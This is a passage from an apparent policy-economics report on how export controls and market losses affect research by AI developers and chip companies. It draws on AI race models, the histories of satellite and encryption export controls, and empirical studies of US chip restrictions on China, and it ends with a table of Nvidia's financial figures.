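| Both companies lose 30 | 70 and 70 | 17.5 and 17.5 | 42.5 and 42.5 |
| The lost 30 passes to the rival | 70 and 130 | 15.9 and 29.6 | 41.5 and 56.2 |

In the case without a cost of defeat, a company that loses 30 percent of its prize cuts its effort by 32 percent. Its rival cuts effort by only 3 percent, because it can now win with slightly less. If the lost customers all move to the rival, the restricted company cuts its effort by 36 percent and the rival raises its own by 18 percent. Total effort then falls from 50 to 45.5, but the rival works harder than either company did before. If the pace of frontier AI depends on the strongest developer rather than the industry's total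 effort, the restriction has increased that pace.

The rival's reaction also depends on who was ahead before the restriction. If the restricted company starts with a prize of 150 and its rival with 100, they spend 36 and 24. A 30 percent loss cuts the restricted company's prize to 105, and the company then spends about 26.2 and the rival about 25.0. The rival spends slightly more, despite gaining no customers, because the two are now more evenly matched.

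A company that fears losing to a rival works harder to begin with and cuts back less when it loses a market. Its stake is what it gains by winning plus what it loses if the rival wins. If the prize is 100 and the loss from defeat is also 100, the stake is 200, and a fall in the prize to 70 reduces the stake by only 15 percent, to 170. The same formula then gives twice the original effort before any restriction, and the restricted company cuts its effort by about 16 percent instead of 32.

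This result holds only if what the developer would lose by being beaten is separate from the restricted market. That is the case if it fears losing customers at home or believes its rival would misuse the technology. But if foreign customers account for 30 of the 100 it stands to lose, the restriction has already taken them, so the stake falls to 140 and the protection disappears.

The formula also assumes that one side's effort doesn't change how productive the other side's effort is. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) relaxes this assumption and uses fundraising as an example. Cautious late-stage investors tend to back the leader, so the leader's spending makes it harder for the trailing company to raise money. Investors looking for the next breakthrough may put more into the challenger as the leader advances. A restriction that forced a leader to spend less could therefore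 help or hurt a trailing developer's fundraising, depending on its investors.

Competition also means a developer can lose more by waiting for an uncertain licence. In the earlier licence example, a developer that lost a tenth of its gain by waiting needed a 77 percent chance of approval before it would start. If there is a four-in-five chance that a rival takes the gain in the meantime, it needs only a 29 percent chance of approval. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan argues that a race to be first explains why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment, even though the usual theory predicts that uncertainty on this scale would make them wait.

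### Races that cut corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of an AI race in which teams choose their level of safety precautions but not how much research to do. Each of n teams receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

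When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety has two effects. It improves the team's chance of winning, which is worth se/μ for each unit of safety given up. It also adds a risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams settle where these balance:

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

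More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. In the last case, the leading team takes the greatest risks when the second team is close behind. When enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still the safest.

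In this model, a smaller market would lower e, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Lowering e from 1 to 0.7 for both teams, with μ at 1, cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to about 29 percent. The teams take more care, but their capabilities stay the same because the model sets them at random. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack consider a voluntary way to shrink the prize, in which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits. Companies need a reason to make that promise, whereas a government can impose an export control without their consent. But the control normally applies only to companies within the government's reach, so their foreign rivals keep the full prize.

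### Races in which developers choose their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each set aside a fixed 5 percent of their computing power for safety and choose how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. The labs race through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each lab also has a value B that it keeps no matter who wins. But faster research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the prize and every lab's B.

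A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly finishing early improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total final value. In Gan's baseline, the expression equals 8.3 percent a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that.

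Gan chose κ so that the labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research. When π falls from 0.50 to 0.25, that share drops to 8.4 percent, and the takeoff period lasts about 29 months instead of 18. The delay is modest compared with the cut in research because the labs' computing power keeps growing. With three labs and B unchanged, halving π requires the prize itself to shrink by two thirds. If the prize shrank by 30 percent, Gan's equations imply a research share of about 26 percent and a takeoff period of about 22 months.

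These responses are large because the labs fear catastrophe. Gan's baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If there were no danger, every lab in the model would put the maximum into research whatever the size of the prize, because Gan's calculation leaves out the revenue from using computing power to serve customers. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and lists the missing revenue among its limits. A developer that thinks the danger is small would respond far less to a smaller prize than the baseline suggests, at least until it ran short of money.

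The 30 percent cut also applies to all three labs. The paper's nearest case for a single lab is a lab that commits to slowing down. If it almost stops its research, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. But this lab does not increase its rivals' prize, unlike a company that loses customers to its competitors.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their research speed at any time. Research has no direct cost, but both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits whenever the more capable of their systems is ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If a restriction took 30 percent of both firms' revenue at every level of capability, neither would change its speed, because racing and holding back would each lose 30 percent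 of their value.

A restriction that starts at a capability threshold works differently because it lowers α, the reward for becoming more capable. Fudenberg and Koh compare two outcomes, one in which the firms race and one in which they keep pace with safety. Let g be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let the hazard above the safety threshold be constant. Of the two outcomes, only racing is stable when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only keeping pace is stable when it is above (1 − g)α. Between those limits, either can last. With g at 0.5, α at 2, β at 1 and a hazard of 0.9, the firms may settle into either pattern. If α falls to 1.5, the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.75, which is below the hazard, so the firms can no longer settle into a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same α, so this result applies to a threshold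 that binds both firms, not to an order against one.

They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them. An export control that delayed releases without slowing internal work could lengthen that period. Each developer would then know less about its rival and have more to gain from secretly moving ahead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a developer cannot run out of money. In the race model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, so a loss of revenue that left firms with less to spend would delay it. Splitting the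 same total resources among more firms increases speed, because each firm shifts resources away from safety.

Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion in an earlier model, where additional competitors make the players less reckless. All players in that model choose the same level of dangerous activity, even when they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. If AI developers behaved like this, shrinking one company's market would change nothing unless that company was the most reckless.

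### Export controls in a model of trade

None of these AI models includes foreign customers. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) includes them in a model of the world economy that is not specific to AI. The model combines the market-size effect with the knowledge that countries gain from the goods they import. Using data on trade and patent citations from 1996 to 2019, Ma and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent rise in trade between two countries increases the flow of knowledge between them by about 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

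They then raised the cost of exporting American dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to China. In the affected sectors, American companies lost sales and did less research. Chinese companies faced less American competition at home and did more research, like the rival that picks up the lost 30 in the contest. Chinese technology in these sectors still fell behind where it would otherwise have been, because the extra research did not make up for the knowledge that no longer arrived with imports. Real income fell by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the United States. In a 2026 version, Ma and colleagues again find that American controls reduce technological progress in both countries.

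They also calculated which taxes or subsidies on trade with China would be best for the United States. A government that cared only about American income would subsidise exports to China in sectors such as information technology, to encourage research at home. One that also wanted to lower Chinese income would tax exports heavily enough to stop them.

Some of this follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, technology eventually grows at the same rate as the population whatever governments do, so a control can change the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Knowledge spreads through traded goods, which may describe AI poorly, because AI researchers also learn from published papers and open-weight AI models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The companies have no use of their own for what they invent, and they don't fear what a rival might do if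 it invented something first.

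## What happened to satellite and encryption companies under earlier export controls?

The United States has twice applied arms-export rules to commercial products in which its companies led the world. It put communications satellites under these rules in 1999 and released most of them in 2014. It limited exports of encryption software through the 1990s and lifted most of the limits in 2000. Sellers lost revenue in both cases, but estimates of the loss vary widely, and many come from the sellers themselves. It is harder to establish whether they also did less research.

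### How satellites became munitions

Until 1996 the State Department controlled satellite exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). That year the government moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's less restrictive rules. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed at launch, engineers from the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led the Chinese to the true cause of the failure. In response to this and other breaches, Congress returned commercial communications satellites and all related equipment to the State Department's munitions list, effective 15 March 1999, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) recounts.

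The State Department denied only about 1 percent of the licence applications that space companies filed between 2003 and 2006. The companies' main problem was delay. They needed an approved agreement before they could begin technical discussions with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. Once the law classed a satellite as a munition, it also treated every part as one, down to a simple bolt, according to *Export Controls on Satellite Technology* (Chao, 2009). It summarised for Congress a 2008 study that Chao had co-chaired at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

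Foreign manufacturers began to advertise products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts controlled under the American arms rules. American companies told the Commerce Department that the European Space Agency had funded the development of such products. The Franco-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor built whole satellites that were sold as ITAR-free, which China could launch on its own rockets. American investigators later found that a US supplier had sold controlled parts for some of these satellites, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the line. Robert Dickman, who headed a professional institute of aerospace engineers, said in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009) that he believed "ITAR-free" marketing had decided six satellite purchases. He thought the greater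 harm was to American parts suppliers, because satellite makers were looking for components free of American restrictions.

### How much of the market did American companies lose?

The American share of the market fell after 1999 on all three of the Air Force Research Laboratory's measures, but by very different amounts.

| What the share measures | Before the change | 1999 to 2001 | 2002 to 2006 |
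|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996 to 1998) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994 to 1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994 to 1998) | 66% | 62% |

The second row overstates the decline. In the late 1990s American manufacturers built most of the satellites for large low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, which temporarily raised the American share. The third row excludes those satellites and shows a loss of 10 percentage points. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, reported a much steeper fall in the American share of commercial satellites, from 73 to 27 percent, in *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*.

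The timing raises doubts about how much of the decline the 1999 rule caused. Satellites take several years to go from order to launch, so customers had ordered many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 before the rule changed. Yet more than half of the fall in the geostationary share had already happened by then. For the same reason, customers must have ordered many of the satellites launched between 1994 and 1998 while the State Department was still in charge, and American companies built 72 percent of the geostationary ones. American companies could therefore dominate the market under arms-export rules as long as the European alternatives were weaker or the licences came faster.

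The collapse of the telecoms boom around 2001, another possible cause, doesn't explain the revenue figures well. Worldwide revenue from making satellites averaged $10.4 billion a year from 1996 to 1998 and $10.2 billion from 2002 to 2006. Over the same periods, average American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The market had hardly shrunk, so American companies must have lost market share to foreign competitors. The crash could still have hurt them more than others, since the totals include government satellites and commercial orders may have fallen even though total revenue barely did.

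European governments also invested directly in their commercial satellite industry, and many American companies complained of "buy European" policies. American rocket makers' share of the international commercial launch market also fell, from 40 to 20 percent, which the laboratory attributes mainly to price and to the end of the low-orbit launches.

Companies reported losing less to the rules than their drop in market share would imply. In a mandatory survey, 202 space companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. That was about 1 percent of their total revenue, but equal to about a sixth of their foreign sales. If American satellite makers had kept their 63 percent share of world revenue, they would have earned about another $2.2 billion a year, roughly four times the reported losses. Other causes may explain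 the difference. The survey also left out sales that never reached the licensing stage, so it would have missed any foreign customers who stopped asking American companies for offers.

AIA estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, which is plausible only if export controls caused nearly all of the lost market share. SpaceNews reported that more than 70 percent of respondents to AIA's own survey of manufacturers had lost sales because of the controls. In a much larger official survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 35 percent of the 995 organisations that used the export control system said the same. They put their losses between 2009 and 2012 at $988 million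 to $2 billion in total.

### What happened to satellite research?

Under the arms rules, the companies in the 2007 survey increased their spending on space research by about 8 percent a year between 2003 and 2006. The federal government paid for almost half of that research. These figures start four years after the rules took effect, so they can't show whether research would have grown faster without them. Based on the estimates for drugs and French exporters, lost sales of about 1 percent of revenue would probably have reduced research by a similar percentage at most. A reduction of that size would be hard to detect when spending was growing by 8 percent a year.

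The CSIS study concluded that smaller suppliers suffered most, because they had fewer people to handle licences and needed a broad range of customers to pay for factories and research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008) also reports that export sales helped these suppliers cover their research costs. The 2007 survey supports this only in part. Multiplying the laboratory's sales figures by the share that companies spent on their own research shows that makers of major components raised such spending from roughly $500 million to $750 million between 2003 and 2006. Spending by suppliers of simpler parts and materials stayed at about $360 million, even though their sales grew by more than a quarter. The laboratory warns, however, that these suppliers may not have separated space research from their other research.

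The record on new products is less favourable than the record on spending. Manufacturers build communications satellites on a standard platform, called a bus, which they adapt for each customer. American companies introduced no new bus for geostationary satellites between the Boeing 702 in 1999 and the survey in 2007, while European companies introduced three and were developing a fourth. American companies may have had less reason to invest in new designs. They may also have only recently renewed their range, or European governments may have been paying for more of the development.

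In the 2014 survey, one hundred organisations said that export controls had led them to alter their spending on space research. Among respondents that used the export control system, 28 percent of universities had altered their spending, compared with only 9 percent of companies. Some respondents avoided products that they could sell to few foreign customers, and one asked, "why develop products with limited customers?" Others gave up joint projects with foreign partners, or projects that foreign staff could not work on. The survey did not record how much money was involved, and "alter" can mean a change of subject as well as a cut.

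Only 19 organisations had moved production or research out of the country. One, a very large company, served all its customers outside the United States from a plant in France. Elsewhere in the survey, a very large company reported that it had set up research facilities abroad to evaluate "ITAR-free" products. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that so few moved because relocation takes considerable resources. But 128 organisations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. The CSIS group reached a similar conclusion, which Chao summarised. The controls may have slowed other countries' space programmes or made them more expensive, but they also gave countries that had been content to buy American parts a reason to develop their own.

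In 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's rules. It kept sixteen critical technologies on the munitions list, along with satellites with military functions. Exporters could now send many items to close allies without a licence, but they still could not send them to China.

### Two versions of the same software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each additional bit of key length doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition. From 1992 it gave rapid export approval to mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Companies designed their products to stay within this capability threshold.

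Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and Canada and one with 40-bit keys everywhere else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decoded a message sent with the export version after trying keys on a network of computers for eight days. As a compromise, Lotus gave foreign customers of its Notes software 64-bit keys but gave the American government 24 bits of each key, so the government had only 40 left to guess.

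Shortening a key costs a software company very little, so a company could keep some of its foreign sales by exporting a weaker version and still develop strong encryption for customers at home. But many companies preferred to maintain a single version, as the National Research Council pointed out in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Some of them sold the weaker product to Americans too, so the export limit lowered the quality of what they offered at home.

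At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. It allowed exports with 56-bit keys for two years if companies promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a customer's key. The government was using access to foreign markets to steer research towards a feature that most customers did not want. It dropped this condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

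### What the encryption industry lost

American companies argued that foreign customers would buy strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University and Network Associates counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 at the end of 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Network Associates sold encryption itself, and the earlier counts came from a company working for the Software Publishers Association, so both had a reason to want a high number. The counts also don't show how many copies customers bought.

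The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group run by the chief executives of American computer companies, warned in the mid-1990s that the industry could lose $30 billion to $60 billion in sales by 2000. That estimate covered whole computer systems, in which encryption was just one feature. The National Research Council thought no one could estimate the cost with confidence, but considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum for the affected market. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded in a joint study that the effect on general-purpose software was probably negligible, because customers seldom chose such programs for their encryption. The NSA had an interest in that finding, since weak encryption made its intelligence work easier.

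Some development work moved abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers who had already written a widely used free encryption library. American rules restricted technical help to foreigners, so the Australians had to develop their products without help from their American colleagues. Sun Microsystems arranged in 1997 to sell encryption software written by a Russian company. That year the makers of PGP, a program for encrypting email, published its source code as books, because the rules did not cover printed text. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and put together a legal international version.

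Encryption research in the United States does not appear to have stopped. In 1997 the American government invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a new encryption standard. Three of the five finalists it announced in 1999 came from teams led by American companies, although a Belgian design won the following year. Designing an algorithm takes a few good mathematicians rather than a factory, so a company can justify the expense without foreign sales. The controls on encryption therefore seem to have weakened products and caused some relocation more than they slowed research.

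### The cost of Cold War controls

*Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by a panel of the U.S. National Academies, estimated that export controls had a direct cost to the economy as a whole of $9.3 billion in 1985. The economist William Finan prepared the estimate by combining a survey of companies with trade and licensing data.

The largest item in Finan's estimate was $5.9 billion in lost exports to other Western countries, compared with $1.4 billion to the Soviet bloc. He added half a billion dollars each for administration, denied licences, lost profits on foreign sales and reduced research. As with satellites, most of the loss was in sales to friendly countries, where customers could legally buy American products but found the process too slow or uncertain.

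The research item is about 7 cents per dollar of lost exports, close to the 6 cents per dollar of expected revenue that Finkelstein later found for vaccines. Finan's estimate is less reliable than Finkelstein's because Finan had no comparable group of companies that were not subject to the controls.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Satellite and encryption companies both lost sales even where the government would have granted a licence, and foreign competitors used the rules as a selling point. People with a greater interest in ending the controls gave higher estimates of the losses. Evidence that research fell broadly is weak for both industries, but companies changed what they developed, and some moved work abroad.

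The AI market's growth is more like that of software in the 1990s than that of satellites. World revenue from satellite manufacturing stayed near $10 billion a year for a decade, so a company that lost a foreign customer could not easily find another. In AI, market growth can make up for such a loss much sooner.

Few companies can supply a large communications satellite or a leading AI model, whereas encryption buyers could choose from hundreds of foreign products. But a satellite operator keeps each satellite for many years, while many AI customers can change suppliers within days or weeks. An AI developer could therefore lose foreign revenue much faster than satellite makers did.

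Government purchases protected American space companies. The CSIS group found that 90 to 95 percent of the industry's revenue was tied to the US government. The Air Force Research Laboratory, whose survey included satellite services, put the government's share of domestic revenue at 55 percent. Either share was large enough for the government to keep engineers employed after foreign orders disappeared. AI developers rely more on businesses, consumers and investors, and those investors may be counting on worldwide sales.

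Encryption was easy to copy because the mathematics was public and the programs were short. Open-weight models are also easy to copy, and a foreign user who has downloaded one no longer needs the developer. A closed model on the developer's own servers is much harder to copy. Frontier capability work is also harder to move abroad than encryption was, because it needs large data centres as well as skilled people, and export rules could prevent American staff from helping. But an AI developer has more reason than a satellite maker to continue its research after losing foreign sales, because a better model is useful to the developer itself and can help design the next one far more than a satellite can.

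## Did chip companies cut research after losing Chinese customers?

The restrictions on American chip companies are the closest measured case of a market limit in the AI industry. The US government has restricted their sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei since 2019, and their sales of AI chips to all of China since October 2022. Their research spending is public, yet estimates of the effect conflict. In one forecast, the industry loses about a quarter of its research budget. A comparison of company accounts found no loss, while several statistical studies found lower sales and weaker patents. Much of the conflict arises because these studies measured different things.

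### A forecast with a fixed research share

The largest figure comes from *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours keeping chip controls to a minimum. The figure is for a hypothetical case in which American chip companies lose the whole Chinese market, which goes well beyond any rule the United States has adopted. Chinese customers bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, half of them from American companies. In a complete break, these companies would lose $76.7 billion in annual sales, out of a worldwide total of $318 billion.

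To get from sales to research, ITIF assumes that the companies would go on spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024. The loss is then

0.177 × $76.7 billion ≈ $13.6 billion,

which ITIF rounds to $14 billion, out of a total research budget of $56.2 billion. Sales fall by 24 percent in this calculation, and research falls by 24 percent because ITIF assumed that the two would move together. The research figure is therefore the sales figure in another form, and it provides no evidence about how companies respond to losing a market.

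ITIF calls the fixed share conservative, arguing that companies generally spend a smaller share of their revenue on research when revenue falls. Under the formula for the research budget given earlier, research can also fall by more than the market. But companies may instead protect their research, since a chip takes years to design and a team of engineers is hard to rebuild. If chip companies responded as weakly as Finkelstein's vaccine makers, who changed their research by about 6 cents for each dollar of expected revenue, the same loss of sales would reduce research by $4.6 billion, or 8 percent. The Boston Consulting Group's estimate, which ITIF cites in support, is larger, at 30 percent.

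The forecast looks less alarming over a longer period. After five years, ITIF expects American chip companies to spend $57 billion on research without the Chinese market, slightly more than they spent in 2024, and $72 billion with it. ITIF also modelled a milder case, closer to the controls that existed in 2019, in which the government blocks sales only to particular Chinese companies and American sellers lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue. Research spending then falls by a little over $1 billion in the first year.

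### What the companies actually spent

Research budgets went up. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher studied the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of chip and chip-equipment companies, in September 2024. He read transcripts of their earnings calls with investors and grouped the companies by whether managers had described an effect from the 2019 Huawei listing or from the October 2022 controls. Companies that described no effect served as the comparison group. He compared each company's research spending in the two years after a control with its spending in the two years before.

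| Control | Measure | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Research spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

The grouping depends on what managers chose to say and what analysts asked, so a company that lost a few Chinese orders and never mentioned them would count as unaffected. Schumacher also built his sample from the index's 2024 members, which leaves out any company that had shrunk too much by then to stay in the index.

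The averages give every company the same weight, so the largest don't dominate the result. But they don't measure the change in the industry's total research spending. If one company doubles a $1 billion budget and another raises a $10 billion budget by 20 percent, the average increase is 60 percent, but their combined spending rises only 27 percent.

Schumacher could not yet count patent applications filed after the 2022 controls to check whether the extra spending produced anything, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after companies file them. He nevertheless writes in his introduction that the companies affected in 2022 had a larger increase in patent filings, although the study's only patent figures are for 2019.

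The AI boom is a more serious problem for the comparison. The 2022 controls applied to the advanced chips that run AI data centres, and demand for them surged in the rest of the world soon afterwards. Companies were in the affected group largely because they sold into the AI market, which is also why their revenue grew faster than that of other chip companies. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the boom. Research spending at the affected companies rose by 68 percent. If the controls had reduced it by 10 percent, it would have risen by 87 percent without them (1.68 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.87), and the accounts don't rule this out. Schumacher himself offers the boom as one explanation, along with government subsidies, continued access to leading customers and suppliers outside China, and the high profits of companies with large market shares.

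The figures for 2019 are more informative, because the later surge in AI demand did not favour Huawei's suppliers. Research grew equally fast in both groups, which counts against a large effect. But the suppliers had lost only one customer, and the phones people bought instead of Huawei's also needed chips, some of which presumably came from the same American companies. Each group also had so few companies that a moderate effect could go unnoticed.

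### Lost sales, jobs and loans

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in *Securing Technological Leadership?*. In their February 2025 revision, they recorded when BIS added Chinese organisations to its export control lists, chiefly the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with certain items without a licence. They used a database of business relationships to find the American companies supplying those organisations at the time. They then compared these suppliers, from three years before the listing to three years after, with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

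In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent further than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. These losses reflect investors' estimates of future profits, not a yearly loss of sales. In the following years the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6 percent fewer people. Banks also reduced their term loans to the suppliers, charged higher interest rates and lent for shorter periods. A listing therefore reduced both the suppliers' own cash and their access to outside money.

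American suppliers gave up more business than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, possibly because they feared these customers would resell the goods or BIS would list them next. They also formed fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues report this decline as 60 to 68 percent, but their coefficients imply about 40 percent. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find additional customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

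US restrictions on certain exports to Russia in 2014 had similar side effects. According to the Census Bureau paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), the affected American companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

The New York Fed study does not measure research. The closest measure it has is capital spending, which did not change significantly. Crosignani and colleagues take this as a sign that the controls left the suppliers' long-term opportunities largely intact. However, capital spending mostly pays for buildings and machines, while chip designers spend most of their research budgets on engineers. The 6.6 percent fall in employment could include some of these engineers.

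If research stays a fixed share of revenue, as in ITIF's estimate, an 8.6 percent fall in revenue reduces research by 8.6 percent. If it instead falls by Finkelstein's figure of 6 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, a company that normally spends 17.7 percent of revenue on research would cut it by about 3 percent. Schumacher's simple averages could easily hide a cut of either size, since research budgets in both his 2019 groups were growing by about 30 percent. His results are therefore compatible with those of Crosignani and colleagues.

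The two studies also cover different companies. Crosignani and colleagues included suppliers of many goods, from electronics to industrial machinery, and their share-price and accounting data end in 2022, before the AI boom had much effect. Their results apply to an average exporter that loses an important customer without a surge in demand elsewhere to replace it.

### Who took over the lost sales?

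Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, has argued publicly that the controls damage American companies. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, the reply to him is that the controls do impose costs and lose sales, but that a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters more. It therefore matters whether those competitors picked up the lost sales.

Trade data show different effects for chips and for the machines that make them. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly exports from the main producing countries between January 2017 and August 2024 to estimate the effect of four rounds of American controls. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, while other countries' chip exports to China did not change significantly on average. Foreign chip makers thus do not appear to have gained the large, lasting increase in sales in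 ITIF's model. The model assumes that they replace every lost American chip within the first year, although ITIF says elsewhere that they would need considerable time to match American designs.

Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change in American exports of chip-making equipment, while exports from other producing countries rose by 66 percent, or roughly $11.5 billion a year. Exports from the European Union more than doubled. Chinese chip makers may have been buying ahead of tighter rules, and they relied more on foreign machines than on foreign chips. Because exports from the United States did not fall significantly, American equipment makers are a poor test of what happens when a company loses its market. But the figures cover countries rather than companies, and American equipment makers also ship machines from factories in Asia. The figures are better evidence that one country's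 controls can enlarge the market of foreign competitors, who then have more reason to invest in research.

### Do patents show a decline?

Patents measure what research produces more directly than revenue does. In a preliminary draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that American suppliers' patents lost value and attracted fewer citations after the United States put their Chinese customers on the Entity List. Like Crosignani and colleagues, they compared affected suppliers with other publicly traded American companies and accounted for customers being added to the list at different times. The suppliers' revenue and employment also fell.

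Liu and colleagues valued each patent by how the company's share price moved in the three days starting with the day the patent office granted it. If a company can no longer sell a product in China, a patent on that product is worth less to its shareholders even when the invention is just as good. The decline in patent value weakens the incentive for further research but does not show that companies have already done less of it.

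Citations don't depend on the share price, so the fall in citations is better evidence of less influential research. But citations would also fall if Chinese companies built less on American technology after a listing, whatever the quality of American patents. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on research spending or the number of new inventions.

Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, also studied American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies, comparing them with similar unaffected companies. Bonnet and colleagues summarise the effect on the suppliers' innovation as negative. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, studied research partners instead of customers. They found that restrictions in particular fields of technology reduced the number of patents from American companies that had worked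 with Chinese collaborators. Losing a partner takes away an input to research, so this finding is weak evidence about the effect of a smaller market. But Chinese customers may also have been a source of technical knowledge, so the finding suggests that some of the decline at American suppliers could have come from broken collaboration.

Some evidence suggests that companies did not cut research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Clayton and others in which companies subject to export controls talked more about domestic investment and research in their earnings calls. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori, 2026) describes how language models can extract such information from large numbers of documents, recording whether a control affected each company and whether the company planned to invest more or less. But managers have good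 reason to sound confident when they speak to investors, so their statements may not reflect what their companies did. The same doubt applies to Schumacher's observation that no manager in his sample reported declining innovation because of the Huawei listing.

Together, the patent studies make it plausible that research declined modestly at the average supplier. They don't show that American suppliers cut their research budgets, and none looks separately at the companies that made the most advanced AI chips.

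### Nvidia's research budget

Nvidia had more to lose than most suppliers because the 2022 controls covered its best products. The figures below are from its annual reports, in billions of dollars. Each fiscal year ends in late January. Revenue from China includes Hong Kong and is counted by where Nvidia sent the bill.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Revenue from China | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
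|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 20% |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 27% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 14% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 10% |

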